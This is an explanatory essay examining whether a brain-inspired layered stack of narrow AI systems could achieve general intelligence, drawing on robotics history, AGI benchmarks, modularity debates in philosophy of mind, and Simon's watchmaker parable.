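# Could a layered stack of narrow AI systems, modelled on the human brain, become generally intelligent?

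## The proposal and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. A narrow AI system performs one kind of task and cannot take up others unless someone rebuilds or retrains it. One proposal for reaching AGI is to stack several narrow systems in layers, with the bottom layer controlling movement, the middle one making short-term decisions, and the top one managing long-term goals. Its supporters describe the human brain as such a stack and infer that a machine with the same layout could be as versatile as a person.

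A layer in this sense is a level of control that has its own time scale and sets goals for the level below it. The rows of units inside a neural network are also called layers, so "network layers" is the safer name for them.

### Dinner for six

Suppose that on Monday a household robot's owner asks it to have dinner for six ready at seven on Friday. The top layer works over hours and days. It turns the request into subgoals, or intermediate targets for the layer beneath, such as a menu by Tuesday, groceries by Thursday, and a stew on the stove by four on Friday. The middle layer works over seconds and minutes. It receives one subgoal at a time, selects the next step (take a knife from the block, put an onion on the board, cut), and reorders the steps if a pan starts to smoke. The bottom layer turns each step, such as grasping the knife, into motor commands, using readings from the robot's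 fingers to correct the grip many times a second.

| Layer | Time scale | Goal it receives | What it sends down | What it sends back up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term goals | Hours to days | Dinner for six, Friday at seven | Stew on the stove by four | Dinner ready, or a warning of delay |
| Short-term decisions | Seconds to minutes | Stew on the stove by four | Grasp the knife | Stew on the stove, or no onions in the house |
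| Movement | Milliseconds to seconds | Grasp the knife | Commands to the motors | Knife in hand, or grasp failed |

Layers pass goals down and results up, and share very little else. Much of the design's appeal is that each layer faces a far smaller problem than the whole dinner, since the movement layer never has to process the guest list and the top layer never has to process finger pressure. A problem moves up only until it reaches a layer that can handle it. If a grasp fails, the middle layer can pick another knife. If an onion is missing, the problem goes to the top layer, which schedules a trip to the shop.

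Now suppose that on Friday afternoon the stove breaks and a neighbour lends a pressure cooker, which no layer encountered in training. The movement layer has no practised motion for the locking lid, the middle layer has no sequence of steps for using the cooker, and the top layer has no estimate of the cooking time. A person would read the manual, make a mistake or two and serve dinner a little late. Whether the stack could do the same is a small test of whether it is general.

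### Earlier layered designs

Robot builders adopted layered designs decades ago for practical reasons. In 1986 the roboticist Rodney Brooks introduced the subsumption architecture as an alternative to robots that planned every move using an internal symbolic model of the world. The lowest layer of his robot Allen steered it away from obstacles, a second made it wander, and a third made it explore. All three read the sensors directly and ran at the same time, and a higher layer acted by blocking or replacing signals in a lower one. Brooks debugged each layer before adding the next one above it. The robots reacted quickly in real rooms, but their layers passed no goals to one another and had little memory, with nowhere to store a fact such as the date of a dinner.

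The three-layer architectures of R. James Firby and Erann Gat supplied what was missing. A controller at the bottom runs fast feedback loops between sensors and motors. A sequencer in the middle carries out a plan step by step and reacts when a step fails, while a planner at the top does the slow computation. This is very nearly the design of the dinner robot. The main difference is that engineers wrote most of those early layers by hand, whereas the proposal would put a learning system in each. The layout is about thirty years old and did not produce general intelligence, so any improvement would have to come from what the layers learn or how they work together.

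The proposal also draws on the philosophical view that a mind consists of mindless parts, best known from Marvin Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet describes the underlying picture of the mind as a wide collection of fairly static, special-purpose programs. He links it to Minsky's 1968 definition of AI, under which the field aims to make machines perform tasks that would require intelligence in a human. A machine with a program for every such task would achieve that aim. Chollet thinks both this picture and its old rival, the mind as a blank slate that can learn anything from experience, are probably wrong. He thinks people start life with some assumptions about objects, agents, numbers and space, and acquire most of their skills afterwards.

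### Three tests of generality

People often announce AGI without giving a test for it. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said of the company's new model GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither statement included a definition of AGI or a threshold for reaching it.

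Narrowness is easier to recognise. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give the chess program Deep Blue as a prime example because it outplayed people at chess but could not apply that ability to anything unrelated. They add that a self-driving car could not submit a valid chess move even with the board in full view of its camera, and that even the best chess program could not find its way to city hall.

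The simplest test of generality is breadth, the number of different kinds of task a system can do. Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed some seventy definitions of intelligence into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises a scheme by Morris and colleagues (2023) that separates breadth from depth, which is how well a system performs on a particular task. A breadth test is easy to run but also easy to beat, because developers who can see the list of tasks can prepare for each one. Chollet objects that a longer list does not change the kind of thing being measured.

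A stricter test compares the system's profile of abilities with a person's. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists based on about a century of statistical work on human ability tests. Each of the ten abilities is worth ten points: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing, and speed. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

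This test doesn't suit the layered proposal well. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills, and planning is worth only one point out of 100, so a stack could have a superb movement layer and planner and gain almost no points from them. Most of the points go to knowledge, memory and perception, which the proposal does not assign to any particular layer.

A ten-part test also invites a ten-part answer, with one specialist for each ability. The total score could then mislead, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this themselves. The abilities depend on one another (following a film takes hearing, vision and working memory together), and a system with 90 points and no long-term storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) puts this worry into the arithmetic by varying an exponent *p* in the average. For ten ability scores *a*₁ to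 *a*₁₀, the general form of such an average is

M*ₚ* = ((*a*₁*ᵖ* + … + *a*₁₀*ᵖ*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, so strength in mathematics can make up for a lack of memory. As *p* falls, the weakest abilities count for more. In the limit as *p* approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and a zero in any one ability makes the overall score zero.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the human profile as a standard altogether. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, and people are poor at many tasks that machines do easily. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, with no principled way to combine these abilities into an overall score. Chollet answers this sort of objection by arguing that any measure of intelligence needs a range of tasks, and that the human range is the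 only one we can assess meaningfully. The dispute matters less for a household robot, because a kitchen is a human environment.

By Chollet's own test, a system is more intelligent the more efficiently it turns its priors (what it starts with) and its experience into new skills. The comparison covers a stated range of tasks and allows for how much those tasks differ from anything the system has met before. The formal version separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it generates. The skill program performs a task, such as playing chess or chopping onions, but the intelligence belongs to whatever produced the program. That distinction is awkward for the layered proposal, because a narrow AI that has finished training is a skill program. The intelligence that produced the programs in the stack may therefore belong to the engineers rather than to the stack.

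ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* similarly defines AGI as a system that can learn every skill people can, at least as efficiently as they do. ARC Prize is the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which grew out of Chollet's 2019 paper. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the newest benchmark. The player enters an unfamiliar game without instructions, and the scorer counts every action it takes on first exposure, including those used to work out the rules. The score for each level is the square of the player's efficiency relative to a human baseline. If the baseline is 20 actions and a machine needs 40, its efficiency is one half and its score is one quarter.

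A large enough collection of specialists can pass the breadth test and fail this one. Chollet illustrates this with a lookup table that stores a vast number of situations and a suitable action for each. For a new situation, the table returns the action for the nearest stored one. Given unlimited training data, such a table can master any video game, but mastering one leaves it no better prepared for the next.

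The same thing can happen in the household. Suppose engineers list ten thousand tasks, train a specialist for each, and add a router, which decides which specialist handles a given problem. The machine can get everything right on a test drawn only from the list. But if the pressure cooker is then added as task 10,001, the router can at best pick the nearest specialist, perhaps the one for saucepans, which leaves the lid unlocked. The engineers must gather data and train another specialist, which takes about as much work as the first did. There has been no transfer, meaning nothing from the earlier tasks made the new one easier to learn. Adding more specialists would cover more tasks but would not produce transfer.

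The example counts only against collections whose members are frozen and share nothing. A stack that could combine old skills into new sequences would cope with new tasks that break down into familiar steps, which may include much of cooking. A stack that contained a strong general learner could pass the test outright, but it would then be hard to credit the stacking for the result.

The most general AI systems of late 2026 are large language models that can work as agents, alone or in teams, and a single model can handle mathematics, office software and unfamiliar games. The leading ones include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the ARC-AGI-3 results of 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software that carries its reasoning over from one move to the next, and 70.3% in the standard set-up,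 where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. With such software, the best of these systems learns new games about as efficiently as people do. GPT-6 Astra, the September predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, had less even results on other tests. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) lists 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office work. These figures date from the week of the launch, and *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) mentions later revisions to five metrics. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), who co-wrote the Hendrycks definition, calls the ARC-AGI result impressive but no proof of AGI.

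### Three claims that need separate evidence

The case for the layered stack conflates a claim about brains, a claim about machines and a claim about method, each of which could be true while another is false.

The claim about the brain is that it is a stack of narrow systems. If so, some lesions (damage to particular parts of the brain) should ruin a person's ability to organise Friday's dinner but leave their grip on the knife intact, and others should do the reverse. That would show that the layers are separate, but not that they are narrow. To test whether they are narrow, we can check whether a region can take on work that normally belongs to another, and whether the same region is active across many unrelated tasks. Three researchers in AI and cognitive science, writing in The Conversation, deny that the brain is either a massive set of task-specific programs or one uniform mass of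 neurons. They describe regions with different properties that together support basic capabilities such as perception, action and memory. A brain like that has specialised parts, but each part serves many tasks, so it is not much like a stack of narrow AIs.

The claim about machines is that such a stack would be generally intelligent. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected something similar in 2005, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel recount: narrow AI would grow less narrow as engineers combined many methods into complex architectures. Only experiments with machines can settle whether the claim is true. In the useful experiments, a layered system and a flat learner, which has a single level of control, get the same practice and are then tested on the same unfamiliar tasks. Ablations, in which experimenters remove or replace one part and measure the loss, can show whether the layers were responsible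 for any advantage. The most important measurement is the amount of training needed to learn each further task. If it falls as the stack gains experience, the stack is doing something that the ten thousand specialists could not.

The brain lends this claim some support. If the brain is a stack of narrow systems, then at least one such stack is generally intelligent, because people are. But that would not show that the parts engineers can now build would work in the same arrangement.

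The most ambitious claim, about method, is that copying the brain's broad layout is enough to get to AGI. Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence* lists imitation of brain structure as one of several routes, and gives as its main difficulty that some biological details may be neither possible nor necessary to reproduce. The claim therefore depends on whether the layout is what matters, and whether engineers can replace the rest (how neurons change with experience, for instance, or what a child lives through) with whatever they have available. The best evidence would come from machines built to the brain's plan, as in the whole brain architecture approach, which connects learning modules in an arrangement modelled on brain regions. If a machine copied the layout faithfully and still could not learn to use the pressure cooker, the layout was not enough. A machine that learned to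 use it without any such layout would not refute the claim, but it would remove much of the reason for following the brain's plan.

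## Arguments for and against generality from a collection of specialists

Philosophers and psychologists argued about whether a mind could consist entirely of specialists long before anyone could build a machine that way. Their arguments were about people, but most also apply to the layered stack because they concern what specialists can and cannot do together. The dispute took its modern form when Fodor (1983), a philosopher of mind, proposed in *The Modularity of Mind* that modules handle perception and language but probably not thought.

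### Fodor's case against modular thinking

A module is a part with its own function and limited inputs and outputs. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, compares a module to a special-purpose computer with a private database. It can use that database and whatever the senses are delivering, but not the rest of what the person knows. Fodor calls this informational encapsulation. The blink reflex is an extreme case. If a trusted friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink, however sure you are that the friend would never hurt you. Fodor thinks vision is encapsulated too, although it is much more sophisticated than a reflex. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with differently angled arrowheads look unequal even to someone who has just measured them.

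Beliefs don't seem to be formed by an encapsulated system, which can draw on only limited information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lays out Fodor's argument for this, which rests mainly on two premises. The first is that anything a person knows may turn out to bear on anything else ("In principle, our botany constrains our astronomy", as Fodor puts it). The second is that the support for a belief depends on how well it fits the whole body of beliefs, including how simple that whole remains. An encapsulated system has no access to the whole, so whatever forms beliefs cannot be a module in Fodor's sense.

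The household robot from the previous section faces this difficulty when it decides whether a beef stew will suit Friday's guests. The answer may depend on a guest's remark in March about giving up meat, on a religious fast, or on a news report about contaminated onions. Engineers could connect the menu module to any of these sources once they thought of it, but they could not list in advance everything that might affect a menu.

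Critics have few good replies to Fodor's argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it needs only the modest premise that thinking is fairly global, and the most promising reply is to drop the requirement that modules be encapsulated. Fodor himself concluded, more pessimistically, that computers as then understood could not do global reasoning at all, because they process symbols one at a time by their form, while relevance and simplicity are properties of whole systems of belief. Pinker replies in *So How Does the Mind Work?* that a mind can be computational without having the architecture of a Turing machine, the step-by-step computer Fodor had in mind.

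Large language models have since weakened the case for Fodor's pessimism about computers. A single model can apply knowledge of botany to astronomy, at least when both are in its training data. But these models also lend some support to his point about modules, since the machines that came closest to general reasoning do not keep a closed database for each subject. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) considers systems for judging what other people think and want. It finds it unclear how such a system could keep its specialised knowledge separate while also using general knowledge of the world, or whether it would then still count as specialised.

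### The routing problem

In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor added an objection to any mind made only of modules. He called it the input problem, and for machines it amounts to a problem about the router. Clarke, in *The Mind Almost Works That Way*, retells it with a mind that has just two modules, one for thinking about triangles and one for thinking about squares:

1. Each module switches on when it meets a particular mark on an incoming representation, one mark for triangles and another for squares.
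2. Something must attach the marks before either module can start.
3. If a single mechanism attaches both marks, it deals with triangles and squares alike. It is then less specialised than either module, and the mind is not modular throughout.
4. If there are two mechanisms, one for each mark, something must decide which representations go to which mechanism, and the argument starts again from step 2.

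The regress would stop if every category were plain to the senses, as triangles and squares more or less are, but most aren't. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed a module for detecting cheats in social exchanges. Something has to recognise that a social exchange is going on before the module can start work, and social exchanges have no typical shape or colour. Fodor thinks picking up the subtle cues takes general reasoning.

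This poses a dilemma for an engineer. A narrow router sends the borrowed pressure cooker to the saucepan specialist, as before. A better router might recognise a sealed vessel, infer that the lid has to lock before the heat goes on, and call the specialists for reading, gripping and timing in the right order. But that router has already solved the difficult part of the problem and the specialists are carrying out its plan, so the router itself has the generality that the collection was supposed to produce.

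One weakness of the argument is that a mechanism can accept every kind of input and still be simple. A postal sorting machine handles both love letters and tax demands without understanding either, because it reads only the postcode. *On the input problem for massive modularity* therefore denies that a wholly modular mind is incoherent in principle. It accepts that a practical version of the problem is real but adds that every theory of the mind faces it. That seems right, though the problem is worse for some designs than for others. A general learner must also work out which parts of its knowledge apply to a pressure cooker, but it can revise that choice partway through the task, whereas a router that has handed the job to one closed specialist may never receive the evidence that it chose wrongly.

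Clarke objects that a general reasoner would stall if it had to classify every situation. In Clarke's example, a customer at a used-car lot does not deliberate about whether this is the sort of place where people cheat. Yet Clarke concedes that some part of the mind, where information comes together, must be non-modular. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much that part does.

### Modules without a central router

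Defenders of massive modularity hold that the mind is modular all the way up, including reasoning and planning. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who gave the thesis its fullest defence in 2006, takes the way out that Fodor's argument leaves open and loosens the definition. A module in this looser sense may consult outside information, just not all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews three of Carruthers's arguments and finds gaps in each:

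- Complex organisms evolve piece by piece, so their parts must be separately modifiable. But some traits come as a package: having two lungs depends on the same development that makes the body symmetrical.
- Animal minds are modular, and human minds grew out of them by small steps. But a long series of small steps can lose a property that each single step seems to preserve.
- A process that could consult everything would never finish. But having access to a whole library does not oblige anyone to read every book in it.

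The philosopher Richard Samuels suggested that a few general problem-solvers with access to a library of specialised programs might do as well as a large set of specialised devices. Language models that call a calculator or a search engine now have roughly that design.

Some defenders loosen the definition further. In *Modularity in Cognition*, H. Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban treat modules as functionally specialised mechanisms, whether or not they are encapsulated. This definition makes massive modularity much easier to believe, but it also makes the theory weaker support for the layered stack, because a module that uses outside knowledge and shares components with its neighbours need not be a narrow AI.

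Other replies are meant to remove the need for the router. In *In Defense of Massive Modularity*, the anthropologist Sperber (2001) proposes that modules compete for limited processing power. A person who wakes to a wet street normally infers that it has rained. On the first of the month, when the council washes the street, the person may remember this and not draw that inference. Sperber argues that no higher process has to retrieve the memory. The date and the wet street together make the fact about street-washing more salient, so the module that uses it gets more resources. Competition among modules can therefore produce a sensible overall result through an "invisible hand", much as prices allocate goods in a market without a planner.

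This works well for the wet street because the person has already learned about the cleaning schedule. Past associations are misleading for the pressure cooker, which is round, metal and on the stove, so the saucepan module would get the most resources. Sperber suggests using a subtler measure than salience. He calls it relevance, and it weighs the effect of a piece of information against the effort of processing it. But he admits that this line of investigation is vague, and a machine would still need some way to estimate relevance in new situations.

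In *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity*, Barrett proposes that mental modules work like enzymes in a cell. Thousands of kinds of enzyme float in the same fluid, and each acts only on molecules that fit its shape. Similarly, modules share a pool of information, and each processes whatever matches its template and returns the results to the pool for others to use. Modules can also attach tags that change how other modules treat an item. Nothing has to sort the pool beforehand, which blocks Fodor's regress at step 2.

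The templates still have to match the right objects, though. If the saucepan template fits the pressure cooker, the wrong module processes it, and if no template fits, the cooker stays in the pool unprocessed. A module that reads the warning on the lid might tag the cooker "sealed under pressure", and the tag might stop the saucepan module. But this works only if the saucepan module already responds to such a tag, so evolution or an engineer must have prepared it for a very similar case. *Why the Enzyme Model of Modularity Fails to Explain Higher Cognitive Processes* (2014) is more critical, concluding that the model escapes the regress only with serious drawbacks.

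The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed a related design in 1988 as a theory of consciousness. In his global workspace theory, many specialised processors work unconsciously and compete for a workspace that holds very little at a time. The workspace broadcasts the winner's message to all the others, and any processor that can use it responds. This comes closer than the enzyme model to meeting Fodor's requirement that anything known may bear on anything else. If the warning on the lid wins access to the workspace, it reaches the modules for gripping, timing and shopping at the same time, including any that were not designed with pressure cookers in mind.

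A broadcast helps only the specialists that can interpret it, so they need a common format. Carruthers suggests that natural language serves as this format in people by combining thoughts from different domains in one sentence. But the more a specialist can do with an arbitrary sentence, the less narrow it is. A timing module that could read "sealed under pressure" and work out a shorter cooking time would already have some general understanding of cooking.

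### Counting the combinations

The best argument for a collection of specialists is arithmetical. Suppose the household stack has 50 modules and can run any four of them in a row, repeats allowed. The number of possible sequences is

50 × 50 × 50 × 50 = 50⁴ = 6,250,000

A fifth step would raise the total to 312.5 million. Engineers could train the stack on only a tiny fraction of these, so it might do many things nobody trained it to do.

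Something still has to find the right order. If only one sequence works and each trial takes a second, trying them all takes 72 days. If 1,000 sequences work, random trials succeed after about 6,250 attempts on average, which takes a little under two hours. If the stack can check after each step whether that step was right, it needs at most 50 trials for each of the four steps, or 200 in total. Subgoals can provide that sort of feedback if someone or something can choose good ones.

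A router is another way to narrow the search. If it shortlists three modules for each of the four steps, only 3⁴ = 81 sequences remain, but the right module must be on the shortlist every time. If the router includes it 90% of the time at each step, independently, the probability of keeping the right sequence is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. On unfamiliar tasks, where the router's hit rate might drop to 60%, the probability is about 13%. Misses compound across steps, so the probability is lower still for longer plans.

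Some tasks also cannot be done by any of the 6.25 million sequences, such as locking a lid when no module can turn it. Adding one module for the lid would bring the total to 51⁴ = 6,765,201, an increase of more than half a million sequences. A stack that could make its own new modules would therefore be far more versatile than one that could only rearrange its existing ones. Most of the arguments for modularity do not address what would make the new modules.

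### Does human expertise work any better?

The same dispute has returned in work on AI. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, distinguish capability, which is success at particular tasks, from intelligence, which is the use of a few compact ideas to solve many different problems. They describe intelligence as doing "more with less" and a growing collection of special-purpose skills as doing "more with more". Their main example of a compact idea is the inverse square law, under which an effect weakens with the square of the distance. With small changes, the law describes gravity, electric charge, sound and light. A calculator also contains clever mechanisms, but it cannot notice that two of them resemble each other or adapt one to a new purpose. A gifted mathematician, they write, is "clearly not just a vast assemblage of diverse calculators".

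They add that monkeys and people can both learn two sets of arbitrary pairings between symbols by trial and error, and that as they learn, their brains come to represent which set is in force. A person who hears the rule in a sentence can reach the same state in minutes. This is a demanding standard for the stack, because an owner should be able to tell the robot "lock the lid before you turn on the heat" and see several layers change what they do.

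Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that people rarely meet this standard themselves. The main evidence is a set of experiments that Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak published in 1980. Participants first read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting an army into small groups and sending them along different mined roads, each safe for a small force. They then had to work out how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also damage healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. When the experimenters presented the story as part of a memory task without mentioning that it might help, 3 of 15 participants (20%) found the solution, and perhaps only one of them had noticed the analogy unprompted. In a further experiment without hints, success rates were 35–43%. When the experimenters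 told participants to use the story, all solved the problem in one experiment, and 76% found a complete or partial solution in another.

Experiments with math problems had similar results. Laura Novick and Holyoak taught college students to solve a problem about planting a garden, then gave them problems with the same structure about marching bands and packaging cookies. Even when the researchers told them which numbers corresponded, only 50–68% succeeded.

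Experts do not escape the problem, in Kilov's view. The cases come from many fields:

| Experts | What researchers tried | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | A virtual-reality simulator for keyhole surgery | Neither years of practice nor number of operations predicted scores; experience with that simulator did |
| Radiologists | Searching *Where's Waldo* pictures | No better than non-experts |
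| Chess masters | Recalling randomly arranged pieces | Most of their advantage over weaker players disappeared |
| Bridge players | Arbitrary changes to the rules | The more expert the player, the harder it was to adapt |
| Accountants | Applying a tax law that replaced an old one | Experts struggled more than novices |

Kilov's most vivid example is a 1998 match in which Garry Kasparov drew 3–3 with an opponent he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier. The result was closer because both players now had computers to calculate tactics, a skill that had apparently accounted for much of Kasparov's superiority. Kilov concludes that an expert's apparent flexibility usually comes from a huge store of separate routines, and that AGI could be an "archipelago of experts", with millions of specialised modules and no unifying principles. To be consistent, anyone who counts brittle specialisation as intelligence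 in people must also count it as intelligence in machines.

The evidence against effortless transfer is strong, even if some of the studies are small. With 15 participants, a rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 48%. The evidence shows that Krakauer and colleagues set a standard that most human thinking fails. But the tumour experiments support only half of Kilov's conclusion. People were bad at noticing that the fortress story was relevant, but they used it well once somebody told them. In the stack's terms, their routing failed, but they could still carry an idea from warfare to medicine. A collection of sealed specialists would not go from 20% to 100% after a hint, because its warfare module could not handle a problem about tumours.

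The studies of experts have a similar gap. They show that a finished skill is narrow, but a surgeon whose years of practice give no advantage on an unfamiliar simulator can still learn to use it, and can learn to cook or speak Portuguese. This illustrates Chollet's distinction between a skill and the process that produces it. Kilov writes that people usually extend their abilities by accumulating knowledge of each new domain. That is plausible, but a collection of specialists has no obvious counterpart to the person who accumulates the knowledge. To learn as people do, it would need a way to add new specialists with reasonable resources.

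Kilov's account of where new ideas come from is the theory of blind variation and selective retention, which holds that creative people produce many candidates without knowing which are good, then keep the best. One finding in its favour is that a scientist's most influential paper is about equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their publications. An archipelago could copy this procedure, but blind variation runs into the counting problem, and telling good candidates from bad in an unfamiliar field again takes judgement that every existing island may lack.

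In 2025, Krakauer and colleagues regarded emergent intelligence in language models as unproven. The ARC-AGI-3 results of December 2026 make it harder to see these models as purely calculator-like. But Krakauer and colleagues also ask for compact internal concepts and low energy use, which a game score does not measure.

### The economic case for specialists

A collection of specialists might win because it is cheaper. In 2023, joining specialists was also the quickest way to build a versatile program. ChatGPT often made illegal chess moves and got sums with large numbers wrong, but a programmer could pass chess positions to the engine Stockfish and sums to the calculation service Wolfram Alpha. Stockfish was built to make only legal moves and played better than any human. The same approach could produce a video essay, with one model writing the script, another reading it aloud and a third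 making the pictures.

These weaknesses no longer show a general limit on single models. Krakauer and colleagues recount that even among older models, accuracy at adding three-digit numbers rose from 1% at 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion, without a calculator module. The leading models of late 2026 solve research-level mathematics problems. The remaining argument for specialists is that an enormous model costs more to run than a small program that does the same job perfectly.

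Suppose a general model costs 20 cents a task, a specialist costs 1 cent, and specialists can handle 90 of every 100 tasks. Sending all 100 to the general model costs $20.00. Sending the 90 routine tasks to specialists and the other 10 to the general model costs $2.90, a saving that would make almost any company want a router. But the general model still accounts for nearly 70% of the smaller bill, and without it those 10 tasks would go undone.

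K. Eric Drexler developed a broader version in *Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He expected very advanced capabilities to come from many AI services, each with a bounded task, rather than from one all-purpose agent. Some services would develop new services, which answers the objection that a fixed collection can't grow. Given a pressure cooker, for example, the system would build a service to operate it. But a service that can develop a competent specialist for any new task is itself remarkably general, so the system's generality would have to lie there.

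Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, apply the idea to networks of AI agents. Their patchwork AGI hypothesis is that general intelligence may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. In their example, a group produces a financial report. One agent plans the work and delegates it, a second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse trends. The first agent then assembles the results. Standard communication protocols would make such groups easy to form, and the low price of specialist agents would give companies a reason to form them. They would judge that a patchwork AGI had arrived if a network routinely solved problems that no member could solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general.

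Some of the premises are now out of date. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could only manage software tasks that take a person less than three hours. A year later, the leading models often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The price argument has held up better, and agents do now work in large teams.

The patchwork is weak support for the layered stack because its agents are mostly language models, which are already broad. The first agent in the financial example also breaks down an unfamiliar job and judges the results, just as Fodor's central reasoner would. The comparison with companies has the same weakness. Although a firm can do things that no single employee can, its employees are already generally intelligent. Tomašev and colleagues also allow for a network without a central planner, in which agents buy skills from one another.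 Prices would then route the work, as salience does in Sperber's account. But a market works well when buyers know what they need, and an agent using a pressure cooker for the first time may not know. Whether teams of agents outperform single agents in practice has to be measured.

### One compact mechanism or many

All these designs conflict with the view that general intelligence is a single mechanism that works on nearly everything. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an exploratory essay, compares the two views. If intelligence is compact, some methods that do not break down into a set of narrow ones can solve real-world problems efficiently. If it is an ensemble, such methods are hopelessly slow or do not exist, and a general intelligence works by selecting, creating and combining narrow problem-solvers.

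If the compact view is right, a system that gets better at predicting the weather by improving its basic method should also get better at predicting illness or the price of onions. If the ensemble view is right, it would have to learn each subject more or less from scratch, so progress towards AGI would be slower and more expensive. The essay leans towards the ensemble view for people, largely because the brain appears to have dedicated machinery for tasks as narrow as recognising faces.

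Human test scores give some support to the view that general intelligence comes from a shared mechanism rather than a collection of specialists, but they are not enough to establish it. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a shared mechanism would produce this pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that separate modules could also produce it if they share parts, because one good or bad component would then affect many abilities.

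Evidence from current AI is just as ambiguous, because the answer depends on whether one looks at how a system learns or at what it has learned. OthelloGPT, a small network that researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues report that some researchers took this as evidence of a compact model of the game, while a later study described it as a large "bag of heuristics". Both descriptions are consistent with the network's simple training rule, predicting the next move, because a simple rule can produce many specialised routines.

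The ensemble view is also compatible with this, since the essay allows a general intelligence to generate narrow problem-solvers as needed. But whatever generates them must work across many domains, which makes it much like the compact mechanism that the ensemble was supposed to replace. A layered stack could therefore combine the two. Its layers could accumulate narrow skills and the whole could still be general, as long as some part of it can learn new skills without an engineer's help.

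## What layering saves a learner, in theory

A stack that acquires its own skills has to practise, which takes time and, in a kitchen, ingredients. The main theoretical argument for layers is that they reduce the practice a learner needs. An early, related argument is a parable about watches.

### Simon's watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus assembles a watch in one go. If he puts it down to answer the phone, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. If he answers the phone, he loses only his work on the current subassembly. Simon calculated that with a 1% chance of an interruption at each part, Tempus would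 take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch.

The true figure is about half that. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, gives a correct method in teaching notes for an MIT course. If *p* is the chance of an interruption at each part, the expected number of steps needed to complete an assembly of *k* parts simplifies to

*E*(*k*) = ((1 / (1 − *p*))*ᵏ* − 1) / *p*

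For Tempus, *k* is 1,000, so he needs about 2.3 million steps to finish a watch. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), each with ten pieces. Each assembly takes him about 10.6 steps, for a total of about 1,174, so Tempus needs about 1,970 times as many. Simon went wrong by comparing the work each man loses per interruption, about 100 parts against 5, which gives a ratio of 20. He should have compared the average number of steps per attempt. Most of Hora's attempts succeed, so his average is nearly ten steps, and the ratio should be about 10.

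Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If the chance of a call falls to one in a thousand, Tempus takes only about 1.5 times as long as Hora. If the phone never rings, Tempus is slightly faster, taking 1,000 steps to Hora's 1,110, because Hora also has to join his subassemblies.

Simon used the parable to explain why complex things tend to consist of stable parts. Evolution can produce a complicated organism far sooner if the intermediate forms, such as single cells, survive on their own. He warned readers not to take the numbers seriously. Saltzer adds that Simon's thesis is about which systems survive, not advice to designers to begin with a hierarchy. A designer may find it very hard to tell the right hierarchy from thousands of plausible wrong ones, whereas Hora knew from the start which ten parts belonged together.

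Simon also used "hierarchy" to mean parts within parts. *Scaffolding layered control architectures through constraint closure* distinguishes this from a hierarchy of control, in which each unit controls the units below it. The dinner robot has both kinds, but the watchmaker parable supports only the use of parts within parts. A learner's finished skill resembles one of the watchmakers' subassemblies, because the robot can still chop onions if Friday's stew burns.

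### Skills and subgoals

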